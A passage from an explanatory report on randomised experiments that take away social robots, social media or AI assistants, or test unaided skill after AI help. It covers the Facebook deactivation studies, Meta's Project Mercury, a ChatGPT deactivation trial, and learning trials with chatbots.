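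Dementia and Parkinson's researchers similarly want to know whether a drug slows the disease or only relieves its symptoms. One method is the wash-out analysis, in which they give some patients a drug and others a placebo, then stop both and see whether the drug group keeps any advantage. McGhee and colleagues point out that patients who get worse during the wash-out may leave the trial, which would make the drug's effect look more lasting than it is. They reviewed 128 trials that used this and other methods, and concluded that none had convincingly shown a drug to slow either disease.

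A robot trial could use the same idea of taking something away from both groups. It would recruit families who had never had a social robot and give half of them a Qrobot and the other half an ordinary new toy that the child was likely to enjoy. After two or three months, a randomly chosen half of each group would hand theirs back. The table shows what average social motivation scores might be eight weeks later under each account, using round numbers close to the actual results for the two robot groups.

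| Account | Robot kept | Robot returned | Toy kept | Toy returned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lasting skill, hidden while the robot is there | 30 | 41 | 35 | 35 |
| Displacement only | 30 | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Parents make up for the loss | 30 | 41 | 30 | 41 |

The existing trial covers only the first two columns, which are the same in every row, so the other two are needed to tell the accounts apart. The difference between children who returned a robot and those who returned a toy measures lasting skill, which is 6 points in the first row and zero in the others. The difference between returning and keeping a toy measures the parents' response, which is 11 points in the third row and zero in the first two. A waiting list would be simpler than a toy, but children on it would have nothing to return, so the trial couldn't separate lasting skill from the parents' response.

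This works only if parents respond about as strongly to the loss of the toy as to the loss of the robot, and they may not, because losing a talking penguin leaves more of the day to fill than losing a set of building blocks. Families could keep a short diary of what the child did and with whom. The diary would show whether the responses differed and would also measure displacement directly. Someone who didn't know which group a child was in should run the main test, with no robot in the room, much as Scassellati and colleagues tested joint attention. A second test some months later would show whether any skill had faded.

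At the end of the trial, the families with toys could receive a Qrobot, which would be fairer and add a second check. Researchers call this a delayed start. The method grew out of a trial of the dementia drug tacrine, described in *A Novel Approach to Delayed-Start Analyses for Demonstrating Disease-Modifying Effects*. Patients who began taking tacrine six weeks late soon scored the same as those who had taken it all along, a sign that it relieved symptoms without slowing the disease. If children who got Qrobot late caught up within days with those who had used it for months, its effects would probably depend on its presence rather than on gradual learning.

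*What should convince a clinician of disease modification in Alzheimer's disease* (Hazan, Liu and Howard, 2026) ranks delayed starts above withdrawal as evidence of a lasting effect, partly because withdrawal may take away a treatment that is helping. That concern is smaller in a trial of a robot whose value is unknown, and families need to know the effect of removing it.

Such a trial would be expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.5 SD between two of the groups, researchers would need about 64 children in each, or roughly 250 in all, which is more than six times the size of the Qrobot trial. Families who become fond of the robot might also refuse to return it, or might buy another. Researchers could first repeat the existing trial with blinded assessors and time diaries, since there would be little to explain if the social differences disappeared.

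### Handing skills over to people

The researchers conclude that a robot for autistic children should be designed to become less central over time. They couldn't modify Qrobot, a commercial product, so they haven't tested their suggestions for doing this.

The first is to build other people into the activities. A game might need a parent or sibling to take every other turn, or the robot might end an exercise on facial expressions by asking the child to find out how someone in the house is feeling. The researchers call these moments handoffs. They would give the boy who could name feelings in pictures practice in noticing them in his sister. When a child is anxious, the robot could start a breathing exercise and then have a parent take over, so that the child also learns to find comfort in a person.

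They also propose fading the robot out. Its sessions would get shorter over the weeks, it would talk less, and it would sometimes pause so that the child turned to a person for help. Parents could answer a weekly message about whether the child had used a new skill with anyone. Their answers would be a rough measure of transfer and far cheaper to collect than clinical test results.

Handoffs make sense on either of the first two accounts of the trial, because they would bring out a hidden skill and reduce displacement. Fading is riskier, because if the robot's calming effect depends on its presence, a child could lose the main benefit the trial found. A product could also follow all of this advice and still fail to help, for instance if children skipped the handoffs or busy parents ignored the prompts.

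Researchers could randomly assign families to an ordinary home robot or one that gradually withdraws its help, then test all the children without a robot. The company that made the second version would have to accept shorter sessions and fewer active users as part of the design.

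## Experiments that take away AI assistants or social media

A deactivation experiment is a randomised withdrawal in which researchers pay people to stop using an online service for a set period. Researchers have run these experiments on social media for about ten years, but only recently on AI assistants. The social media experiments are far larger, and most of their difficulties also arise in experiments on ChatGPT. Like the home robot trial, deactivation experiments measure what current users gain or lose by stopping, which may differ from the effect of never having started.

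### Four weeks without Facebook

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid American users to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. The median user asked for about $100 to deactivate. Deactivating freed about an hour a day on average. People spent less time online overall, and more time watching television alone and socialising with family and friends. Their subjective wellbeing rose by about 0.09 standard deviations. They also knew less about the news and were less politically polarised.

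Judging by the price, four weeks of Facebook was worth $100 to a typical user, yet giving it up left people slightly happier. After the experiment, people who had deactivated used Facebook much less than the control group and valued it less. Allcott and colleagues suggest that the usual ways of valuing such a service may overstate what consumers get from it. That follows if people learned something about Facebook during the break, but if the break only weakened a habit, $100 may have accurately reflected what Facebook was worth to them beforehand.

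### Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 election

Two of the same economists then led a much larger experiment with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the results, which an economics journal published in 2026.

Participants used their platform for at least 15 minutes a day and had agreed to give it up for $25 a week. The researchers randomly chose 27% of them to stay off it for the six weeks before the 2020 presidential election. The rest, the control group, stayed off for only the first week. Because both groups deactivated, everyone knew the study was about quitting, so the groups were less likely to differ in what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. Before and after, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in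 the past four weeks.

| | Facebook | Instagram |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 19,857 | 15,585 |
| Reduction in time on the platform | 37 minutes a day | 20 minutes a day |
| Reduction in time on all phone apps | 9 minutes a day | None detected |
| Improvement in emotional state | 0.060 SD | 0.041 SD |
| Where the median user would end up | 52.4th percentile | 51.6th percentile |

This is roughly as if 4% of people had answered the questionnaire by saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". Psychological interventions such as cognitive behavioural therapy improve wellbeing by 0.27 SD on average, more than four times the Facebook effect. The Instagram result is less certain because it was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the 61 outcomes in their plan.

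The study's evidence of an effect is strong for Facebook (p < 0.001), though the effect is small. The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) nevertheless took the study as little evidence that social media hurts its users. The effect may be small partly because of what people did instead. Among the roughly one-quarter of participants with phone-tracking data, those who left Facebook moved about three-quarters of the freed time to other apps, and those who left Instagram moved all of it. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, W was mostly another app. The experiment therefore shows that Facebook was slightly worse for people's mood than the mix of things they replaced it with, but provides little evidence of how it compares with an evening with friends. People in the 2018 experiment reported a bigger shift to offline activities, but they were estimating their own time.

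On both platforms, heavy users gave up more time by deactivating but did not benefit significantly more than light users. Minutes of use would therefore have been a poor guide to who was better off without the product. Age and sex may be better guides. Deactivating Instagram improved emotional state by 0.111 SD among women aged 18 to 24, and deactivating Facebook helped people over 35 more than younger people, but the researchers hadn't planned these comparisons. They also applied standard non-experimental methods to their own data and got estimates that were wrong in unpredictable directions, which is another reason to be cautious about the surveys of companion users.

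Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the experiment, mainly because few people click on such invitations. Eight of the 27 authors worked for Meta, although the academics had the final say over the analysis and text, and Meta could not block publication. Participants quit while their friends stayed, so the results don't show what would happen if everyone quit.

The experiments also measured outcomes other than mood. *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election* (Allcott, Gentzkow, et al., 2024) reports that deactivation reduced political participation, mostly online. People who deactivated Facebook knew less about general news, though they may also have believed less misinformation.

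### Project Mercury

Meta had also planned its own deactivation experiment. Much of the public information about it comes from Lieff Cabraser's *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a court brief for American school districts that are suing Meta and other platforms. The brief is one side's selection from internal documents, which were not public when the lawyers filed it.

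According to the brief, Meta's researchers designed the study in late 2019 under the code name Project Mercury. They planned to ask randomly chosen people to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month, and to combine surveys by the research firm Nielsen with usage logs and data from their phones. They thought their design was much better than those of outside studies. In pilot tests, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison.

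Meta then ended the project, saying that the "existing media narrative" about the company had biased participants' answers. Nick Clegg, then its head of global public policy, asked colleagues whether that could explain the whole effect. Another employee worried that staying silent would look like tobacco companies hiding what they knew about cigarettes. In December 2020, US senators asked Facebook whether it could determine if heavier use by teenage girls was correlated with signs of depression or anxiety, and the company answered no.

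Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the company stopped the study because its methodology was flawed, and accused the plaintiffs of relying on cherry-picked quotes, according to a Reuters report published by KSL as *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, court filings allege*. In posts covered by Fast Company, he added that the pilot had failed to overcome "expectation effects". He argued that people who thought Facebook was bad for them felt better when they stopped using it, so their improvement was not evidence of Facebook's actual effects.

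That is a fair objection to any experiment in which people know they have quit and rate their own mood, but it is a better reason to improve a study than to abandon one. The 2020 election experiment, whose authors included Meta employees, reduced the problem by having the control group deactivate too, and it found an effect in the same direction. The brief doesn't give the number of people in the pilot or the size of the effects, so Project Mercury adds little to the published evidence about Facebook. It is more useful as an example of what can happen when a company tests its own product privately and doesn't have to publish the result. A senior Meta data analyst has defended keeping such research internal, telling a Tennessee jury that outsiders would misinterpret and misrepresent it, according to Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*.

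### Two weeks without AI assistants

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapted the election experiment's design for 625 American ChatGPT users between May and July 2026. All used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, had used it for at least a month and were willing to give up AI assistants for $40 a week. The researchers randomly assigned 306 people to go without AI assistants for 14 days and 319 for one day.

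A Chrome extension blocked 36 AI services. It also checked each person's ChatGPT history for new messages, which would also reveal use on a phone. It didn't check the history of other assistants, so the researchers relied on people to report using those on their phones.

Few of these people used ChatGPT as a companion. About 84% said they used it most often for productivity, and relationships or personal reflection made up only 3.2% of their conversation topics. Participants completed a survey at the start, four more surveys and short daily questionnaires during the study, and another survey two weeks after it ended. The table shows how much more the two-week group changed than the one-day group.

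| Outcome | Difference (SD) | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loneliness | −0.10 | 0.028 |
| Social support | +0.10 | 0.015 |
| In-person interactions | +0.18 | 0.019 |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | 0.053 |
| Social interactions, reported daily | +0.15 | 0.007 |
| Time spent socialising, reported daily | +0.13 | 0.077 |
| Time spent working, reported daily | −0.05 | 0.576 |
| Loneliness two weeks after the study | −0.16 | 0.016 |

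Emotional state and general wellbeing did not change significantly. According to the abstract, deactivation significantly increased the time people spent socialising, but the average difference between the groups was not significant. The gap did widen significantly over the two weeks.

### Asking a person instead

Zhao and colleagues suggest that a work tool could affect someone's social life by saving time that they then spend with others, or by replacing the contact that comes with asking people for help. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe, for example, has one less reason to ring their mother. Taking ChatGPT away seems to have increased socialising, whereas it should have reduced it if the time-saving effect were larger.

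People's own accounts give some support to displacement. When the researchers asked the two-week group how their social interactions changed, 41.5% of the answers described an improvement, 42.3% little or no change, and 8.8% a mixed or worse experience. In 18.8% of the answers, people said they had sought out more interaction. Only 7.7% explicitly mentioned turning to people for something they would otherwise have got from AI, such as brainstorming with colleagues. Slightly more, 9.2%, mentioned free time or fewer distractions from spending less time on their devices.

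The researchers also tested whether changes in social life after one week could account for the difference in loneliness at the end. In separate analyses, time spent socialising accounted for about 0.03 SD of that difference and satisfaction with social interactions for about 0.05 SD. These figures are weaker evidence than the main comparison because the researchers assigned people to give up AI, not to socialise more.

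All the evidence about time with other people comes from participants' estimates, which may overstate any change. In the Facebook experiments, the shift to offline life looked smaller once researchers had data from phones. People worked about as many hours without AI, but the trial didn't measure how much they got done. If they put tasks off until the trial ended, as some people did in the South Korean diary study, their working hours wouldn't show it.

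### Heavy users and long-standing users

When people gave up ChatGPT, loneliness fell more among those who had had an account longer (p = 0.021). The time they had spent on it each day did not predict how much their loneliness changed. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over time, so taking it away changes more.

OpenAI's Nick Turley gave all 100 points to long-term retention. By that measure, ChatGPT's greatest successes would be the people whose loneliness fell most without it. They may still have been better off with ChatGPT overall, because loneliness is only one outcome. The trial did not assign when people opened their accounts, and early adopters may differ from later ones in their jobs, age or social lives. The result for daily use is also imprecise, with uncertainty nearly as large as the trial's main effect.

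Two weeks after the study, the people who had gone without AI for longer were still less lonely, and they felt more competent and more in control of their lives. They also reported spending much less time using AI than the control group did (a difference of 0.43 SD). But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT usage data, the difference in use between the groups was small and not significant. Perhaps the people who shared their data were unusual, or the reduction was in other assistants. Or people who had spent two weeks without AI may have wanted to believe they had cut down, which would make their other answers less trustworthy too.

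### Dropouts, expectations and a changed plan

In the two-week group, 86% of people completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day control group, who stood to earn $5.71 for abstaining instead of $80. If the extra 12% who left the control group were less lonely than those who stayed, deactivation would seem to reduce loneliness more than it did. To produce the whole 0.10 SD difference between the groups, those who left would have had to be about 0.7 SD less lonely than those who stayed (0.10 × 86 ÷ 12), which is unlikely. But a difference of less than 0.1 SD between them would be enough to make the result non-significant. This rough calculation ignores people's earlier answers, which the researchers used in their analysis. Their results were also similar when they gave more weight to the kinds of people who had dropped out.

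The team had registered a plan to compare the first survey with the last, but their main analysis uses all five surveys and adjusts for demographic characteristics. There are good reasons for the change, and they report that an analysis closer to the original plan gave estimates of similar size. Those estimates could still be less certain, and a modest loss of certainty would raise the p-value for loneliness from 0.028 to above 0.05. The plan also treated loneliness and emotional state as separate hypotheses that needed no correction. The simplest correction for testing two outcomes would raise the p-value for loneliness to 0.056.

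Stone's objection to Project Mercury applies here because participants knew how long they had gone without AI and rated themselves. If they had believed that AI is generally bad for people, their reported mood should have improved too, but it didn't. A more specific belief that AI isolates people would fit the results better.

The trial also excluded anyone who wanted more than $40 a week to give up AI. Judging by Brynjolfsson and colleagues' survey, most AI users would have accepted $40 or less, but giving up AI could have very different effects on the minority who value it most. For example, someone who relies on ChatGPT to cope with a disability might lose more than someone who uses it for recipes.

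### How many people a small effect requires

Zhao and colleagues planned their sample to detect an effect of at least 0.3 SD, three times the size of the one they found during the study. For a simple comparison of two equal groups, an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of d SD requires this many people in each group:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

A result has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant at the usual 5% level. If the true effect is exactly that large, the estimate will fall below the threshold half of the time. If the true effect is 0.84 standard errors larger, the chance of a significant result rises to 80%. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so an effect a third as large requires nine times as many people.

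| True effect | Example | People per group, one survey | People per group, five surveys |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.30 SD | What the AI trial planned for | 175 | 44 |
| 0.10 SD | Loneliness without AI | 1,570 | 393 |
| 0.06 SD | Mood without Facebook | 4,360 | 1,090 |
| 0.04 SD | Mood without Instagram | 9,810 | 2,450 |

The last column shows how much repeated measurements can reduce the required sample. Some people are consistently lonelier than others, and comparing each person with their own starting score removes those lasting differences. Suppose they account for 80% of the variance in loneliness scores, and temporary fluctuations account for the other 20%. The change between two surveys includes the fluctuations in both, so its variance is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 of the original. Averaging four later surveys reduces the second part to 0.05, for a total of 0.25. The required sample shrinks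 in proportion, to a quarter of its original size.

The AI trial, with just over 300 people per group, was therefore better able to detect an effect of 0.10 SD than the simple formula suggests. Its p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.19 to −0.01 SD. A trial with that precision would detect a true effect of 0.10 SD about 60% of the time, so the finding is plausible but needs repeating. The follow-up result has a wider interval, from about −0.30 to −0.03 SD, and gives no good reason to think the effect grew after people got their assistants back. The trial also doesn't show that giving up AI has no effect on mood, because a trial of this size would probably have missed a benefit as small as the one from leaving Facebook.

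### Valuing a service and feeling better without it

People can demand $100 to stop using a service and still feel better once they stop, because the price reflects everything they get from the service, while a questionnaire about mood or loneliness measures only part of it. A translator who saves five hours a week with ChatGPT may have good reason to want it back after two weeks without it, even if asking colleagues for help made those weeks less lonely. Facebook users who deactivated their accounts were happier but less informed, and some of them might reasonably prefer to be informed.

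People can also misjudge the effect on their own wellbeing because it is so small. Anyone's mood varies from week to week by far more than 0.06 SD, and people can't observe how they would have felt otherwise. The inconvenience of losing a service is much easier to imagine, so it probably has more influence on the price people name. For social media, the price also reflects the disadvantage of being the only one to leave.

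Habit can keep people using a product even when they think they would be better off using it less. The school districts' brief describes Meta's 2019 interviews with 24 people whose Facebook use the company classed as "problematic". Most had deleted the app or deactivated their account at least once to cut down, but none had found a full solution. Once they returned, they would have counted as active users like anyone else.

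In the 2018 Facebook experiment, people were asked to name a price again after a break, which gives some idea of how far their first price reflected habit or a mistaken forecast. In a future AI trial, researchers could ask people who had just gone without their assistants how much they would want to be paid to go another two weeks. If the price fell, some of what they first asked for to give up ChatGPT would look like habit or misjudgement. If it rose, they had probably discovered how much they relied on it.

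## Tests of skill after the AI is removed

Unlike the withdrawal trials, experiments on learning include a group that never had the product. Researchers randomly assign people to study or practise with or without AI, then take the AI away and give everyone the same test. The difference in average scores estimates R − N in the earlier notation, the effect that remains once the tool is gone. It is positive if people learned more with the tool than they would have without it, and negative if they learned less.

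### Assisted performance and learning

A score that someone gets while an AI is available partly reflects the tool. It measures assisted performance rather than learning, which is a change in what the person can do alone. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews a 2025 experiment by Fan and co-authors in which participants with ChatGPT support wrote better essays, but there was no detectable difference in how much they learned or how well they could apply it elsewhere.

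Better work done with AI can be valuable even if the person's unaided skill doesn't improve. Someone who needs one letter to a landlord benefits from a good letter, whoever wrote it. Unaided skill matters more when the person is trying to learn, or has to notice the AI's mistakes.

### Maths practice in a Turkish school

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested two chatbots on nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. Both ran on GPT-4, a model that OpenAI released in 2023. GPT Base worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. GPT Tutor included input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the researchers' university. A control group had only traditional resources, such as textbooks. Pupils attended a lesson, practised with whatever their group had, and then took an exam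 without help. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* gives the results:

| Group | Practice score, compared with control | Exam score without AI, compared with control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | No significant difference |

These percentages are relative to the control group's score. If that group had solved 30 of every 100 practice problems, pupils with GPT Base would have solved about 44 and pupils with GPT Tutor about 68.

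Pupils who had practised with either chatbot did not do detectably better on the exam than pupils who had used a textbook, although anyone judging by practice scores would have concluded that both chatbots helped and that GPT Tutor helped a great deal. Bastani and colleagues think pupils used GPT Base as a "crutch" and missed the practice they needed. The safeguards in GPT Tutor largely prevented that loss, but the study did not show that the tutor taught more than ordinary homework does.

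GPT-4 is well behind the models pupils use now. A current chatbot could solve almost any school maths problem, so practice scores would probably be higher and be an even worse measure of the pupil's own skill. A newer tutor might also explain things better, though we can't learn that from this trial. But pupils with a plain chatbot can still get the answer without working it out, and a more capable model makes that easier.

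### Fractions with GPT-5

Some evidence suggests that the problem persists with newer models. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave American adults a series of fraction problems. Some participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The assistant already had each solution, so typing "answer?" was enough to get it. After 12 problems it disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more alone. The participants who had been given the assistant solved 57% of these, compared with 74% in the control group (d = −0.45), and skipped more of them.

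The first experiment probably overestimated the harm because Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three practice problems. This removed people who couldn't do fractions from the control group, but many such people in the AI group would have passed by using the assistant's answers. In a second experiment, the researchers instead screened everyone on three easy problems before making the AI available. Among the 585 people they kept, the gap shrank to 6 percentage points (71% against 77%, d = −0.20), and the difference in skipping was no longer significant.

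Fifteen minutes is too short a time to forget how to subtract fractions, so people in the AI group may instead have learned less from practice, or cared less about the last three problems after losing an easy source of answers. Their pay didn't depend on correct answers. A drop in motivation would resemble the rebound in drug trials and might pass quickly, so a second test a day or two later would help distinguish it from reduced learning.

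Liu and colleagues also asked people in the second experiment how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | Share of AI group | Test problems solved alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mainly to get answers | 61% | 65% |
| For hints or clarification | 27% | 76% |
| Not at all | 12% | 89% |
| Control group | – | 77% |

People chose how to use the assistant, so we can't conclude from the table that asking for answers does harm and asking for hints doesn't. Those who said they had ignored the assistant (third row) did 12 points better than the control group, and an assistant they hardly used is unlikely to have taught them fractions. They were probably better at fractions or more determined to begin with, even though all the groups had scored about the same on the three easy problems. The people who asked for answers may also have differed from the rest in ways that didn't show in their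 scores on those problems.

### Programmers and an unfamiliar library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied people learning something new for work. They gave 52 programmers two tasks using Trio, a Python library (a package of ready-made code) for running several operations at once. None had used Trio before. Half could ask an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

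Tamkin works at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Shen did the research in the company's fellowship programme. Anthropic reports that the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI 67%. The gap in the paper is slightly smaller, at 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The effect is large either way (d = 0.74, p = 0.01), though its exact size is uncertain with only 52 people.

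The AI didn't save a significant amount of time, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it. But it did help people finish both tasks within the 35-minute limit. All 26 programmers with AI did so, while four of the 26 without it ran out of time. The gap in quiz scores was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them alone, and this frustrating work may have taught them the most.

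Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the AI group and sorted people into six patterns of use:

| Pattern | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked AI to fix or check code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
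| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The people who kept asking AI to fix or check their code took the longest, made many requests and had the lowest scores. A usage dashboard would show them among the product's most engaged users.

These groups are tiny. The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the programmers who had no AI, while the other 12 averaged about 33%. People also sorted themselves into the groups, so if more capable or curious programmers were more likely to ask for explanations, the explanations may have contributed less than they appear to from the table.

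### Undergraduates who learned more

Contractor and Reyes found the opposite overall result. In their trial with undergraduates, described at the start, access to AI raised unaided test scores by 0.28 SD immediately and by 0.21 SD a week later, though the later gain is less certain (p = 0.068). Essays from the study session were also 0.34 SD better in the AI group, but ChatGPT may have written parts of them. A week later, everyone wrote a new essay on the same topic without AI, and the AI group's essays were still 0.24 SD better (p = 0.083).

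Some of the immediate gain may come from cheating. Students with AI access were 9.6 percentage points more likely to admit using unauthorised help on the first test. Contractor and Reyes estimate that rule-breaking accounts for about a fifth of the gain, although leaving out everyone who admitted it cuts the gain to 0.15 SD. They found no rule-breaking in the second session, so the later results don't have this problem.

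Students judged their learning poorly. Those with AI scored higher than the control group but rated their knowledge no higher. Students without AI guessed that it would have raised their later score by 25.5 percentage points, more than six times the actual effect. Access to AI also made the session somewhat more enjoyable (p = 0.063), so enjoyment and learning rose together. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, both groups reported high enjoyment even though one learned much less than the other.

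Contractor and Reyes had a research assistant read the students' ChatGPT logs and classify how each had used it. The table shows how much each type of user differed from the control group, in standard deviations.

| Use of ChatGPT | Students | Test, same day | Test, a week later | Essay, AI allowed | Essay, a week later without AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To explain or give feedback | 46 | +0.34 | +0.24 | +0.09 | +0.23 |
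| Both | 20 | +0.58 | +0.28 | +0.89 | +0.25 |
| To do the writing | 7 | +0.29 | −0.24 | +1.50 | −0.14 |

The students who had the AI do the writing submitted by far the best essays but showed no benefit a week later. Students who asked for explanations got almost no immediate advantage on the essay but kept most of their gains on the test. A product team that compared the students by the quality of their finished work would have wrongly concluded that the first group benefited more.

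The row for students who had ChatGPT do the writing is very uncertain because it covers only seven people, and a language model that classified the same logs put 18 in that group. The students also chose their own approach. Those seven knew more about their topic at the start, answering 43% of questions correctly, compared with 27% among those who wanted explanations, so they may have felt less need to study.

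### Assigning people a way of using AI

Random assignment can get round this problem if researchers steer some people towards explanations and others towards ordinary use of the same tool. Contractor and Reyes list six experiments of this kind, including Bastani and colleagues' comparison of GPT Tutor with GPT Base. Steering improved later test scores in four of them:

- Instructions that made the chatbot withhold answers raised scores by 0.18 SD in the Turkish trial.
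- Written guidance for learners raised them by 0.22 SD.
- A required sequence of prompts raised them by 0.78 SD.
- Making learners take notes raised them by 0.13 to 0.14 SD.

In a fifth experiment, a tutor that guided students step by step produced about the same knowledge gains as ChatGPT. In the sixth, written guidance made students paste in fewer questions but didn't improve their exam results. Together these experiments are much better evidence that the way people use AI affects what they learn than the patterns of use people chose for themselves, and they suggest the effect is usually modest. But they compare one way of using AI with another, so a gain can simply mean that steering prevented a loss, as it did in Turkey.

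Making AI help slightly harder to get might also improve learning. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) randomly varied how easily participants in a logic-puzzle experiment could get help from an AI. People asked more often when help was easy to get. Between the first phase and the last, in which nobody had AI, participants' rate of earning rewards rose by 1.32 when help had been easy to get, 1.66 when it had been harder to get, and 1.95 when there had been none. The difference between easy help and no help reached only p < 0.10 in a one-sided test, so it could easily be chance. If the difference is real, a company that made help easier to get would increase usage and reduce learning.

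Withholding answers isn't always necessary for people to learn. In the 2024 trial *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, 274 people practised maths with help written by ChatGPT, help written by human tutors or no help. ChatGPT's help consisted of worked solutions. The group that received it had learning gains of 17%, compared with 1.85% for the group without help, and did not differ significantly from the group helped by human tutors. A worked solution gives the answer but also shows each step, and a learner who follows the steps can use them on the next problem.

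The timing of the help may also matter. In a trial with about 100 University of Minnesota law students, those who used AI early in their work did better later, even without it, according to *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, an American Arbitration Association interview with one of the researchers. But the blog Midwest Frontier AI points out that the comparison group also had AI, as an editor at the end. The trial therefore supports using AI to understand the material at the start rather than to polish a finished draft, but it doesn't show how either compares with working without AI.

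### Experienced lawyers and less-educated adults

Most of these experiments lasted an hour or less, but Autor and co-authors studied 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms, randomly giving some of them AI for three months. The Signal, an AI newsletter, reports that the quality of these lawyers' work with AI was 0.38 SD higher at 90 days. On a final test without AI, they still did 0.32 SD better than the control group. Two independent raters, rather than the lawyers themselves, scored each piece of work, according to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*.

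Junior lawyers improved most while they had the AI, but senior lawyers kept their gain after it was removed (0.45 SD on the unaided test). Among the juniors, both good and poor results became more common, and Contractor and Reyes describe the trial as finding no improvement for juniors overall. A firm that looked only at assisted work would have thought its juniors were learning fastest. Perhaps senior lawyers can see why the AI's draft is better and remember it, while some juniors accept the draft without working out why.

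That doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because it implies that less-educated people should also keep less of what AI gives them. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) found otherwise. The study gave 1,174 adults in Argentina a business problem to diagnose and solve in an email to their boss. Access to an assistant based on GPT-4.1 improved the emails of less-educated participants by 1.24 SD and those of more-educated participants by 0.83 SD. Everyone then answered follow-up questions without AI. Less-educated participants who had used AI did 0.17 SD better than those who hadn't. Among more-educated participants, the gain was small and not significant.

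Less-educated participants therefore kept only about a seventh of their gain, though this comparison is rough because the email and the questions are different tests. The questions also came minutes later and were about the same business problem, so someone could answer them by remembering the AI's diagnosis, without having become better at diagnosing problems. A patent lawyer working on a new draft needs to have retained more than the answer to an earlier problem, so the two trials may not contradict each other.

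### Effort, incentives and time saved

The Argentine trial also suggests why help sometimes lasts. In a later version of the paper, Cruces and colleagues report that people who used the assistant heavily wrote good emails regardless of their own time and effort, but did substantially better on the follow-up questions only if they had also worked hard. Participants chose how hard to work, so effort may not have caused the better scores, but the finding fits the other results. Fixing one's own error, following a worked solution and asking why some code works all take far more effort than pasting in an answer.

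Contractor and Reyes explain this with an economic model in which a student puts effort into research and writing, and learns from both. A chatbot that explains things helps the student learn more from each minute of research, which encourages more research. A chatbot that writes the essay removes one reason to work, because the student's own effort no longer improves the result. A student who cares only about the grade then has little incentive to learn, but one who cares about the subject, or expects a test without AI, still has reason to learn.

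If this is right, people should learn more with AI when they have something to gain from learning. The trials that describe their incentives fit that prediction:

| Trial | Task and pay | Unaided result with AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shen and Tamkin | Finish as fast as possible, for a flat fee | 0.74 SD lower |
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | Do your best, for a flat fee | 0.20 SD lower |
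| Contractor and Reyes | Learn the topic, with lottery tickets for correct test answers | 0.28 SD higher |
| Cruces and colleagues | Solve the problem and answer questions, with pay for doing well | 0.17 SD higher among the less educated |

Four trials are too few to settle the matter, and these differ in many other ways, including the subject and the kind of test. Learning fractions or coding also requires practice in a way that learning facts about blockchain doesn't. Researchers could test the idea directly by offering a random half of the participants in a single trial a bonus for their unaided score.

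The other big difference between these trials and ordinary homework is study time. Contractor and Reyes report an average gain of 0.19 SD across 14 other experiments that gave students AI and then tested them without it, so learning losses are not the usual result. But in their own experiment, students had little else to do in the laboratory, and both groups studied for about 33 minutes. At home, many people use AI to finish sooner.

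In the control group, the share of correct answers rose by 25.7 percentage points over the session. Access to AI added another 7.2, so students with access learned about 28% more in the same time. As a rough estimate, if learning is proportional to time, they could match the control group in 78% of the time (1 ÷ 1.28), or about 25 minutes instead of 33. Students who stopped before that point would learn less than the control group, though the point would come somewhat sooner if the last few minutes of a session teach less than the first.

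Contractor and Reyes cite a study of Chinese secondary-school students by Strömberg and co-authors that fits this calculation. AI users who spent as long on their homework as students without AI did as well in exams. Lower exam scores were concentrated among the AI users who finished fastest.

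## Measurement choices that make a product look beneficial

An analyst with accurate data can still get the wrong answer by comparing the wrong people or asking people at the wrong time. The case below is invented, so readers can compare each mistaken estimate with the true one.

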